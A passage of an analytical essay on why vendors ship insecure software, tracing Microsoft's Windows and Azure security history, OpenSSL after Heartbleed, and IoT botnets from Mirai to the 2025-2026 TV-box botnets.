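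The two PHP flaws of October are an ambiguous case. Researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, so defenders knew about them. But word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget (December 2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Someone had also tried to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. In Nappa and colleagues' data from 2008 to 2012, the first record of an exploit came between 0 and 602 days after disclosure. One emergency can't establish a new average, but it shows that even a user who installs every patch on the first day can be too late. The damage seems to have been limited at first. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass break-ins, according to SC Media UK (October 2026) in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed,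 but mass attacks remain elusive*.

How well repair keeps up seems to depend on who does it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). *Sell First, Fix Later* would predict this, because Microsoft can spread the cost over an enormous number of customers.

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software is much less encouraging. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. The true figure may be higher, because some reports were probably recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. But if vendors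 repaired only 4% of what defenders found, an attacker at the bottom of Anderson's table would have more than 950 usable bugs instead of almost none.

AI may also help to write patches. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in a post collected under *Entries Tagged "computer security"*, doubts that it will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because a patch needs broader testing and a better understanding of the whole system. If AI could also test patches, large organisations would spend less time checking each update, a delay that vendors can't shorten by hiring more programmers.

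### Has repair been good enough anyway?

Andrew Odlyzko, who argued in the 1990s that platform vendors put developers before users, thinks that patching insecure systems has worked tolerably well. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), he asked why the giant disasters that experts had predicted for decades hadn't happened, and why the world was doing so well with such insecure computers. He answered that people can't build secure systems, and wouldn't put up with them if they could, because they want more flexibility than such systems allow.

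Odlyzko thinks that the physical world makes up for the weaknesses of computers. Anyone can forge a signature on a fax, but a single forged fax seldom does serious harm, because the deal usually also involves meetings, phone calls and bank transfers. Criminals who steal money online need accomplices to launder it, and accomplices make mistakes. He would put less effort into perfect code and more into keeping records, checking transactions against their context and slowing down the dangerous ones. Electronic voting with a paper record is one of his examples.

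In a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM, he added that patches generally make systems more reliable as they accumulate. He also argued that well-known precautions would have prevented most of the damaging attacks, and that organisations had skipped those precautions because security was not very important to them.

The vulnerability figures fit this view quite well. If attackers exploit only 1.4% of recorded flaws, most flaws never hurt anyone, and a vendor that tried to remove them all before release would waste most of its effort. Odlyzko also noted in 2010 that many weaknesses had been known for a long time without anyone exploiting them.

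But a growing economy is a weak test of whether vendors do enough before release. Suppose better testing would cost $100 billion and prevent about $300 billion a year in losses in a world economy of $100 trillion. The testing would be worth it, but nobody would notice the losses in the growth figures because they are only 0.3% of output. Odlyzko's evidence shows that insecurity hasn't been ruinous, but vendors could still be doing much too little about it, especially if most of the losses fall on others.

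Odlyzko conceded to the interviewer that there would surely be a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" one day, and that companies that had lost large databases of personal information now saw they had been wrong not to invest more. But he argued that solar storms and human error can also cause disasters, so it is better to prepare to recover from all of them, such as by keeping good backups, than to rebuild every system from the ground up.

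Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, agreed that things had gone well so far, but worried that this would change once computers could act on the physical world. Odlyzko's safeguards mostly work because people have time to notice a fraud and reverse it, for example by cancelling a bank transfer, but a car crash can't be reversed.

The two also interpret the history of large breaches differently. In *What Will It Take?*, Schneier (2023) wrote that he had waited decades for an incident big enough to make policymakers act. One candidate was the 2015 theft of personal information about some 22 million Americans with security clearances. Odlyzko could argue that the weak response supports his view, because society saw the losses and decided it could live with them. But a breach that costs each of 22 million people $100 does $2.2 billion of damage without giving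 any of them much reason to campaign for a new law. A weak political response is therefore poor evidence that repair has been good enough for the people who bear the losses.

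## Case histories of Windows, Microsoft's cloud and OpenSSL

If market incentives lead vendors to ship first and secure later, a vendor should neglect security while it competes for a market and invest in it once customers are locked in. That shift takes years, so one way to test the argument is to follow a single vendor for that long. A case history can show whether events came in that order, and sometimes what reasons people gave at the time, but not how often vendors behave this way.

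### Windows from 1995 to 2004

Anderson blamed the weak protection of Windows in the 1990s on Microsoft's need to keep programmers happy while it was still winning the market. In 1999 a US court found that Microsoft had a monopoly in PC operating systems.

The worms Code Red and Nimda, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, spread through Microsoft's software in 2001. Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, followed in 2003. Microsoft had already patched the flaws that Code Red, Slammer and Blaster exploited, in Slammer's case about six months earlier, but too few customers had installed the patches.

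On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" that took nearly the opposite approach to "get it right by version 3". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces it in full. Gates wrote that when staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security. He praised the teams that worked around the clock on fixes, but wanted new design methods to reduce the number of flaws that needed fixing.

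Microsoft planned to have 7,000 programmers stop development for all of February 2002 and train in security, according to a USENIX slide on Gates's memo that cites the *New York Times*. Assuming a programmer cost $150,000 a year, that month would have cost about $88 million, not counting any sales lost to delay. By April, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2002) was warning that the initiative might delay the next round of products.

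In August 2004 Microsoft released Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update that turned on a firewall by default and pushed users towards automatic updates. The same year it made the Security Development Lifecycle compulsory. This development process includes working out likely attacks during design and a final security review before release. The next version of Windows, Vista, reached consumers only in January 2007, more than five years after XP, partly because Microsoft had moved staff to security work.

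Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* reports that ten years after the memo, security experts inside and outside Microsoft agreed that the company had made Windows much harder to break into. This was their opinion, not a measurement. Within days of the memo, Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) had warned that progress towards trustworthiness is harder to judge than improvements in speed or features.

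### Why Microsoft changed

Microsoft neglected security, won the market and then invested in security, which fits the argument well. But the worms explain the timing of that investment better than dominance does, because Windows had already dominated PCs for years by 2002. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* names Code Red, Nimda and an earlier virus, "I Love You", as the attacks that led Gates to write the memo. Gates himself mentioned the previous year's viruses and the attacks of 11 September, and wrote that the company's reputation had become more vulnerable.

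Customers were also unhappy. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, Swoyer (2002) quoted Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC, who was surprised that Microsoft was only then hearing complaints that users had been making loudly for some time. So some buyers did care about security, contrary to the strongest form of condition 2. But their complaints had achieved little for years, presumably because most of them had no alternative supplier.

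The memo also had a commercial motive. Microsoft was about to launch .NET, its platform for web services, in a market where it did face serious rivals. *Gates* (Fisher, 2002), a trade press article, described the memo as an effort to repair a poor reputation for security as the launch approached. Gates wrote that some companies were slow to do business online because existing platforms weren't good enough. In early 2003, shortly before the launch of Windows Server 2003, he e-mailed millions of customers, partners and employees about the initiative's progress, a message reprinted in *Gates Memo*. Microsoft was therefore using security as a selling point as it entered a contested market, where, on the simple version of the argument, it should have cut corners. The likely reason is that the worms had made insecurity visible to buyers.

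The change was also less sudden than Gates's memo suggests. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) counted it as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the engineer Michael Howard recalls spending two hours in December 2001 explaining vulnerabilities to Gates, who then read Howard's book on secure programming.

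The most plausible explanation is that the worms made the change urgent and dominance gave Microsoft time to make it. A vendor with a close rival on the desktop could hardly have let five years pass between versions. Dominance may also have made the worms hurt Microsoft more. When nine in ten PCs run Windows, most victims of a Windows worm are Microsoft's own customers rather than outsiders. But with only one company to look at, we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

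### The race for cloud customers

In 2014 Microsoft was behind again, this time in renting out computing power and storage over the internet. Amazon was far ahead of Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, and Satya Nadella, the new chief executive, staked the company's future on catching up. If market pressure leads companies to ship first and secure later, Azure's security should have suffered.

Andrew Harris, who joined Microsoft that year, says it did. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, published his account in 2024. Harris worked on a team that responded to break-ins at Microsoft's most sensitive customers. He found a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services, which lets employees log in once to use nearly every program they need at work. An intruder who had already broken into a customer's own server could copy a secret key from it and forge login tokens. With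 those, the intruder could enter the customer's cloud accounts as any user and leave hardly any trace.

Harris wanted Microsoft to tell customers to turn off the single login until it had a lasting fix. Microsoft's security response centre declined to act because an attacker would first have to get into the customer's server. Harris says a product manager, Mark Morowczynski, then gave him other reasons for not acting. A warning would alert attackers, and government employees, who log in with smart cards, would lose the use of those cards for cloud services. The change could also hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a Pentagon contract worth billions of dollars. The single login was also one of Microsoft's advantages over Okta, a competitor whose users had to log in twice.

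Other former employees described the same pressure. Nick DiCola, Harris's former manager, said product teams would do whatever it took to win a new market, because customers tend to stay with the product they buy first. The people making the decisions therefore believed that condition 1 held. Nate Warfield, who worked in the response centre, said people in Azure were promoted for releasing new features, not for fixing security bugs.

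Harris left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian state hackers had planted malicious code in another company's software updates to get into American government networks. The hackers used the weakness Harris had found to steal data from the cloud. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

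Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that it takes all security issues seriously, and that its assessment of this one had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. There is some support for this, because when the security firm CyberArk raised the same weakness with a private group of about ten researchers, before publishing it in 2017, the other members were dismissive. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate in 2021 that the attackers had used the technique in 15%, or nine, of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified, though he acknowledged other victims.

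Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft, and the managers he named did not return ProPublica's calls. But three former colleagues remember him complaining at the time, and an official at the New York Police Department confirmed that Harris had warned him. This is good evidence that Microsoft received the warnings and rejected them. The evidence for why it rejected them is weaker, because Harris is the only source for the reasons Morowczynski gave.

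Microsoft won part of the Pentagon contract, alongside Amazon, Google and Oracle. By mid-2024 its shares had risen 106% since the SolarWinds attack became public. Much of that rise came from Azure and AI, so it doesn't measure what the attack cost the company, but any cost was small next to the gains from the cloud.

### The stolen key of 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, investigated and published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024.

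The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft's systems let in anyone with a login token signed by such a key, so a careful company replaces its keys often. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand and stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made business e-mail accept it too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service. Microsoft still didn't know how they had got the key when the Board finished its review in March 2024.

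The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the company had moved away from the principles in Gates's memo. It recommended that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially.

The decision to stop replacing keys illustrates condition 2. Customers notice an outage at once, but they cannot see that a signing key is seven years old. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a much stronger reason to prevent the outage than to replace the key.

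The rest, though, looks more like neglect of an established product than the result of a rushed release. Microsoft had designed the consumer login system more than 20 years earlier, and had since automated key replacement in its business system but not in the older consumer one. That would fit Jo's model, where firms with many loyal users have little to gain from security.

The Board's comparison with Microsoft's rivals is a bigger problem for the argument. Google had rebuilt its login system so that it could check each credential against a record of those it had issued. Amazon's system signed each request so that the signature could authorise only that action. Oracle gave each customer a separate pair of keys. All three were competing for the same customers as Microsoft. Google's cloud business was smaller than Microsoft's and had more catching up to do, so if a race were enough to produce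 weak security, Google should have had it too.

Google more likely adopted better controls because hackers had broken into its systems in 2009, in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. At Google, as at Microsoft in 2002, an embarrassing attack seems to have mattered more than market position. However, the Board learned about the systems of Microsoft's rivals largely from those companies, which had every reason to describe them favourably.

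The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for a premium licence that recorded who had opened each mailbox. The British victims had no such records. Some buyers, then, will pay for security, which gives a vendor a reason to leave it out of the basic product and charge extra. The Board said that cloud providers should stop this practice and supply such records at no extra charge.

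### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, four months after it disclosed the intrusion, and it expanded the programme after the Board's report. In *Security above all else* (2024), published that May, Microsoft promised to put security before all other features and to base part of its senior leaders' pay on meeting security plans. The pay rule addresses the problem that Warfield described, at least for senior leaders. Microsoft announced the rule while it was still competing hard for cloud customers, rather than waiting until it had won the market.

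Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time on security for 11 months. That is 374,000 engineer-months, more than 50 times the 7,000 planned for February 2002. Microsoft calls it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the claim because this time the company didn't halt development of its main products. The halt matters for the ship-first argument, in which time is the scarce resource, because a company as rich as Microsoft can hire thousands of people for security and still release new features on schedule.

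According to the latest update, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. The previous report, from November 2025, covered 28 objectives, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*. If there are still 28, the other ten have made less progress.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant logins now protect 99.97% of user and device combinations at the company, and that Microsoft has shut down 1.4 million unused apps. It also reports that default settings stop 83% of the company's software build systems from fetching code from unapproved sources, but the other 17% still can.

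These figures are Microsoft's own count of the precautions it has taken, and they don't measure how often attackers still get in. Counting the flaws it fixes, such as the 1,400 in October 2026, wouldn't help either, because a high number can result from bad code or from a thorough search. Robert Joyce, a member of the Review Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its foundations. His statement is worth more than the company's own praise because he is one of its official critics, but it also describes effort rather than results.

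Some evidence for the ship-first argument comes from comparing teams within Microsoft, which share a chief executive and a history. A security practitioner writes on the blog Unmitigated Risk that the Windows team appears to have kept up its security work better than others at the company. This fits the argument, because Windows had long since won its market and Azure hadn't. But it is one person's impression, and the difference could also be due to the worms having hit Windows.

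### Recall

Within weeks, a Windows feature called Recall became an early test of "security above all else". Recall regularly takes screenshots of the user's activity so that the user can search them later. Microsoft planned to release it on 18 June 2024 with a new line of AI-capable PCs. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft's Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* reports that the original version kept screenshots and activity logs in unencrypted files. Anyone who broke into the computer could therefore have read a record of the owner's recent activity.

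Journalists and security researchers objected loudly to Recall. On 7 June Microsoft announced that the feature would be off by default and have more encryption, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft announces Windows 11 24H2 is still coming despite Recall controversy*. Microsoft then called off the broad release. It said in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that volunteer testers would get the feature first, and cited its promise to put security first.

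Recall is evidence both for and against the argument. Microsoft came within days of shipping a sensitive feature with weak protection in a new market, a month after promising not to do this. It then delayed the feature, which it might not have done if only an expert could understand the flaw. Anyone can see the danger in an unencrypted folder of screenshots, and researchers were able to criticize the feature before release because they had an early version.

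The security of the rebuilt Recall is still disputed. In March 2026 the researcher Alexander Hagenah reported to Microsoft that a program running under the user's own account could extract Recall's data after the system had decrypted it. Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, and Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* agrees. Both argue that malicious software already running as the user can do great harm anyway. The response centre gave Harris a similar answer in 2017, saying that an attacker would already have to be inside the customer's server. Microsoft may well be right this time, but the Harris case shows why a vendor shouldn't be the only judge of whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability.

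### OpenSSL, which had no market to win

OpenSSL is a free library of code that programs use to encrypt their connections. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL disclosed on 7 April 2014, let attackers read passwords and private keys from a server's memory. It had been in the library for two years. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that 24% to 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were exposed. OpenSSL was also the default encryption library on Android, and manufacturers shipped more than a billion Android devices in 2014.

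The OpenSSL project had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Nearly 1,500 reported issues were waiting for an answer. The developers had once run a tool that scans code for errors, but Walden found no mention of the tool in their records between January 2009 and May 2014, the month after Heartbleed.

None of this was due to a race to market, since OpenSSL had no sales to lose by waiting. The cost of delay, d in the formula for the best release date, was therefore close to zero. With d that low, the formula gives a very long period of testing, even if the developers bear only a tiny share of the losses. This result is wrong for OpenSSL because the formula only works if there is somebody to do the testing.

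After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up a fund that paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. Donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members. Changes to the code rose from about 46 a month to about 169, and from July 2014 a core member had to review each one. The developers deleted old code, including support for insecure protocols, and the library shrank by about a tenth. The version current at the time of Heartbleed had 42 automated tests, and the version current in 2019 had 152.

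The number of reported vulnerabilities gives a strange picture of this improvement.

| | Before Heartbleed | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 64 | 91 | 22 |
| Average per year | 4.0 | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| Average severity (out of 10) | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

These counts are a poor measure of OpenSSL's security because they depend on how hard people search for flaws. They were lowest when almost nobody was looking after the library. Only 5 of the 91 flaws reported from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The rest were older, and removing them made the library safer. The later figure of 7.3 a year is still slightly higher than the average of 7.0 for the last four years before Heartbleed, although the newer flaws were less severe. Counts of Windows flaws before and after 2002 would have the same problem, because the worms and the memo also made people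 search harder.

Walden compared trends before and after Heartbleed, which is a reasonable method, but he had only one project and one event. Money, public attention and new volunteers all arrived within months of each other, so he could not determine which had the largest effect. The number of people who had contributed code rose from 51 before Heartbleed to 554 after it, though more than half of the later contributors made only one change.

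OpenSSL shows that under-funding can cause insecurity without any race to market. Suppose 10,000 companies rely on a free library, and better testing would save each of them $1,000 a year. Four developers at $200,000 each would cost $800,000 a year and save the companies $10 million. But a company that hired even one of them would spend $200,000 to save itself at most $1,000, so each waits for someone else to pay. Conditions 1 and 5 play no part here, but conditions 2 and 3 hold, because few users could judge the code and the losses fell on users rather than developers.

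The two causes call for different remedies. Less competition would not have helped OpenSSL, and making two part-time developers liable for the losses would probably have made them quit. But the companies that built products on the library got to market sooner by using free code, and almost none of them paid to have it checked, so OpenSSL's lack of money may have come partly from their hurry. ProPublica's sources describe Microsoft's security response centre as perennially understaffed, but Microsoft, unlike OpenSSL, had the money to hire more people whenever it chose.

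### Cases that went wrong

People wrote these histories because something had gone badly wrong, so the decisions in them look worse than they may have seemed at the time. Microsoft's response centre received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. At 1,000 a month, about 36,000 would have arrived in the three years before SolarWinds. Even if the staff had judged 99.9% of them correctly, they would have made 36 mistakes, and a journalist working backwards from a disaster could find one of those mistakes and a frustrated employee who had been right. Nobody wrote such histories of the rejected warnings that never led to an attack. To know whether the centre was careless, we would need a random sample of its decisions, including the reports it was right to reject.

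This selection of cases also leaves out evidence that would support the argument. If shipping first wins markets, some careful vendors must have released late and lost theirs. Few people have heard of those vendors, and nobody investigates a product that failed without a breach. The Windows and cloud cases also come from one company, with the same culture and some of the same old code, so they are closer to one example than to several. The Review Board's comparison of cloud providers is more useful than any single case because it included firms that had not suffered the same intrusion.

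## Firmware surveys and attacks on connected devices

The histories of Windows and Azure cover only Microsoft, while evidence on connected devices covers many manufacturers. Researchers can download the firmware (the software built into a device) of thousands of products and count hijacked devices across the internet. Device makers also face less pressure from customers to improve security. Microsoft improved Windows after worms hit its customers, who knew what had happened and complained, but camera makers seldom hear such complaints.

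### Why devices are harder to secure than PCs

Suppose a vendor sells 50,000 cameras at $30 each and makes $2 on each one. Hiring an engineer for $200,000 a year to keep the firmware patched would cost $4 per camera per year, twice the profit on the sale. For software on 200 million PCs, the same engineer would cost a tenth of a cent per machine. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why condition 2 matters more when margins are thin. In the coupon experiment, buyers valued automatic updates at about $12, enough to cover three years of patching for one camera. But if buyers can't see security or won't pay for it, the vendor has no spare profit to fund it.

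Short sales periods matter for condition 4. If a vendor sells a model for one year and people use it for eight, the vendor needs repair to work well enough only during the first year, because later patches protect people who have already paid.

Devices also contain parts and code from several suppliers. A brand may buy a finished design from one company, which got the chip and its basic software from a second company and an encryption library from volunteers. This strengthens condition 2, since the seller may know as little about the product's security as the buyer does. It also slows repairs, because a patch may have to pass through several companies before it reaches a device.

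An infected camera still works, so its owner has no reason to return it or avoid the brand next time. The harm falls on whomever the attacker chooses to attack, which strengthens condition 3. Even if someone else notices the infection, telling the owner is difficult. Antonakakis, April and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that nothing publicly indicates who owns a device and that no established channel exists for reaching that person. Many devices also lack automatic updates, so condition 4 fails completely for the public. This hardly matters to the vendor, which can skip repair altogether if its customers don't notice infections.

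Condition 1 is much weaker for most devices than for operating systems, except for devices that work only with one company's smart-home system. A camera doesn't become more useful when the neighbours buy the same one, and switching brands usually costs little more than the price of a new camera. A device maker may still hurry, because missing two months of a twelve-month sales period loses a sixth of the sales. But the maker can try again with the next model, so low prices and hidden quality must explain more of the insecurity than they do for Windows.

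### The Mirai attack of 2016

On 1 August 2016, malicious software called Mirai began hijacking cameras, video recorders and home routers to form a botnet, a network of devices controlled by an attacker. Antonakakis and colleagues tracked its growth by recording all traffic to 4.7 million internet addresses and identifying Mirai's probes by their distinctive pattern.

A device infected with Mirai sent probes to random addresses, looking for Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine remotely. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten logins chosen at random from a list of 62. Many were factory settings, such as the password 888888 on video recorders made by Dahua. If one worked, Mirai sent the address and login to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed a copy. The new copy shut down competing malware, waited for commands and searched for more devices to infect. A device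 with one of the 62 logins had about a one in six chance of infection on each visit, but around an 80% chance after ten visits.

Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in its first 20 hours. The number settled at 200,000 to 300,000 in September and briefly reached 600,000 in late November, after a new version had begun exploiting a flaw in home routers. Infections initially doubled about every 75 minutes, compared with every nine minutes for the Windows worm Blaster. Mirai could spread widely at this slower rate because so many devices still had their factory passwords and their owners didn't notice the infections.

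The attackers used the botnet for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. On 21 September they sent 623 gigabits per second to *Krebs on Security*, the website of the journalist Brian Krebs. If 250,000 devices took part, each sent about 2.5 megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one video stream, so their owners might not have noticed.

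On 21 October, attackers flooded Dyn, a company whose servers helped browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services that used Dyn, such as PlayStation, and disrupted the other sites incidentally. Over five months they observed 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims, including Minecraft servers, a Liberian phone company and a Russian cooking blog.

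Nobody has totaled the losses, but they clearly fell mostly on people who had neither made nor bought the devices. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infections, while half the victims were in the United States. Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Cisco were among the makers with the largest numbers of identifiable infected devices, although Antonakakis and colleagues could identify fewer than a third of the responses they collected. For these makers, λ was probably close to zero.

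Internet providers seem to have done much of the cleanup. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5% between September and February, which suggests the company took action. When the November version of Mirai caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, the company quickly patched its customers' routers through automatic updates. It had a much stronger reason to act than a camera maker because its customers had lost their connections.

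Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the factory password in place, so the device could soon be infected again. From July to September 2017, the security firm SecurityScorecard still found 34,062 internet addresses with signs of infection, according to The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017).

### What surveys of firmware have found

Factory passwords are easy to spot, but the Cyber Independent Testing Lab (CITL), a small American non-profit, looked for basic protections that buyers couldn't see. One, address space layout randomisation, loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who has found a bug doesn't know where to send the program next. Another, the stack guard, stops a program when something has overwritten a check value in its memory. Both make many bugs harder to exploit, though they don't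 remove them, and programmers can usually turn them on with a compiler setting.

Decipher's *Data Shows IoT Security Is Moving Backward* describes how CITL downloaded firmware from vendors' websites, unpacked it and tested each program inside. The final survey covered 22 vendors, 1,294 products, 4,956 firmware versions and 3.3 million program files dating from 2003 to early 2019, according to Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* (2019). Updates were more likely to remove protections than to add them. No vendor showed a positive trend in 15 years.

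CITL's chief scientist, Sarah Zatko, told Computerworld in an interview for *IoT vendors ignore basic security best practices, research finds* that "the free market on its own isn't doing much". She hoped large buyers could make a difference. They can employ people to test a product before ordering thousands of units, which gets around condition 2.

Later work by Conti, Portokalidis and Xu, with a co-author from CITL, examined more than 10,000 firmware images and also found that devices largely lack the protections common on PCs and phones. *AutoFirm* (2024) checked 6,901 images for outdated versions of 349 software projects. It found that makers rarely update the libraries they use, so known flaws stay in the firmware for several years.

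Suppliers may be partly to blame for the missing protections. Boing Boing's *Assessing the security of devices by measuring how many difficult things* (2019) explains that rival makers had the same weaknesses in CITL's data, which suggested that they built their firmware with the same tools. But *Beyond Smart Homes* (2026), a study of 14,696 device vulnerabilities, found that most affected only one vendor, and that a vendor's products tended to share the same kinds of weakness. Both findings can be true if the missing protections come from shared tools and most individual bugs come from each vendor's own code. The share of single-vendor flaws may also be too high, because someone who finds a flaw in one brand of camera doesn't always check the others.

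Device security has improved in some respects. The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE (2022) found far fewer passwords written into the firmware of home routers than in its 2020 survey, though basic protections were about as common as before. More recently, Mandalari reported progress in closing devices' open network ports, but much less in encryption. Makers thus seem to have improved most on the kinds of weakness that Mirai made notorious. Publicity may explain this, as may the bans on default passwords that some governments had begun to pass.

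These surveys may make the industry look better than it is. A vendor that publishes no updates has no firmware to download, so the worst vendors are probably missing from CITL's sample. According to the IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (2026), smaller and newer vendors still lag far behind public expectations in how they handle reports of flaws. The measurements also poorly predict which devices attackers will take over. Mirai logged in with a valid password, so a device with every protection on CITL's list would have been just as easy to infect.

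### Television boxes and the botnets of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 an attack reached 31.4 terabits per second, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. That is about 50 times the traffic that Mirai sent at Krebs's website. According to PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026), Cloudflare, which protects websites against such attacks, attributed this one to the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets.

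In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against these two botnets and two others, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected more than three million devices, mostly equipment such as video recorders, cameras and routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The botnets' operators sold access to other criminals, some of whom demanded money from victims. Some victims reported losses and repair costs of tens of thousands of dollars.

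Kimwolf grew by infecting Android television boxes, which stream video to an ordinary television. Many of these boxes contain software for a "residential proxy" service, which rents out the owner's internet connection to strangers who want their traffic to appear to come from a private home. *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (Krebs, 2025) described one such product, Superbox, which cost about $400 and offered more than 2,200 paid channels and streaming services with no monthly fee. It was sold through the websites of Best Buy and Walmart.

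A home router normally blocks strangers from reaching the devices behind it. But many proxy services had a flaw that let their customers connect to other devices in the same home, and the operators of the Kimwolf botnet used it to infect millions of TV boxes. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that a start-up called Synthient published the method in January 2026, and dozens of proxy companies fixed their networks. The botnet then broke up into smaller pieces. The proxy companies' repair helped most, but it left the boxes as insecure as before.

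In November 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) announced the end of a botnet of more than 1.3 million boxes. The group concluded with high confidence that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had built the botnet itself and sold criminals access to its customers' devices. Android devices have to pass Google's security tests, but Videostrong got around them by loading the malware when the buyer first switched the box on. Krebs adds that the same malware was also in karaoke machines and telehealth devices.

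| Botnet | Devices | How they were exposed | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 at its peak | Factory passwords, later also a router flaw | DDoS attacks |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, to March 2026 | More than 3 million | For Kimwolf, boxes with proxy software that let attackers into the home | DDoS attacks of about 30 terabits per second |
| XCPE, to October 2026 | More than 1.3 million | The maker's own malware | Proxy services and advertising fraud |

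GreedyRat, another botnet of television boxes, may earn its operators about $70,000 a month, and one of their accounts alone had more than 450,000 active devices, according to ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026). Each hijacked box would therefore earn at most about 16 cents a month, or less than $6 over three years. A maker that earned $2 on each sale could still nearly quadruple its profit by taking that money for itself. At least one of GreedyRat's routes into the boxes was a maker's own firmware update, so automatic updates help only if the owner can trust whoever sends them.

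Taking down a botnet doesn't repair the devices in it. Bada (2026) reports in *Boîtiers Android TV* that a new version of the Kimwolf botnet had been running since February, before the March seizure. This version keeps its instructions on the Ethereum blockchain, which is much harder to seize than a server.

Attack counts don't show a clear effect of the March operation either. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, just after the operation. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, which Cloudflare thinks may reflect the operation, but the delay makes this hard to judge. Attackers also increasingly bounced traffic off badly configured servers in the first half of the year, so hijacked devices were not responsible for every large attack.

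### Haste or cost-cutting?

These measurements are good evidence that many devices are insecure and that this harms third parties. They are much weaker evidence that racing to market is the cause, because a vendor racing a rival and a vendor saving money on testing could ship identical firmware. In the worked example on release dates, a vendor that bore a fifth of the losses shipped at once because it had a close rival. With the same figures, a vendor that bears only a fiftieth of the losses ships at once even without a rival if a month of testing costs it $0.5 million, which might be only the testers' wages.

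CITL's results seem better explained by vendors saving money or not caring than by a rush to launch. A vendor that left out protections to meet a launch date could add them in the first update, as "get it right by version 3" implies. Instead, updates removed protections more often than they added them, even though turning on a compiler setting takes little time. Still, the engineers may already have been rushing to finish the next model, or the supplier's tools may not have offered the setting.

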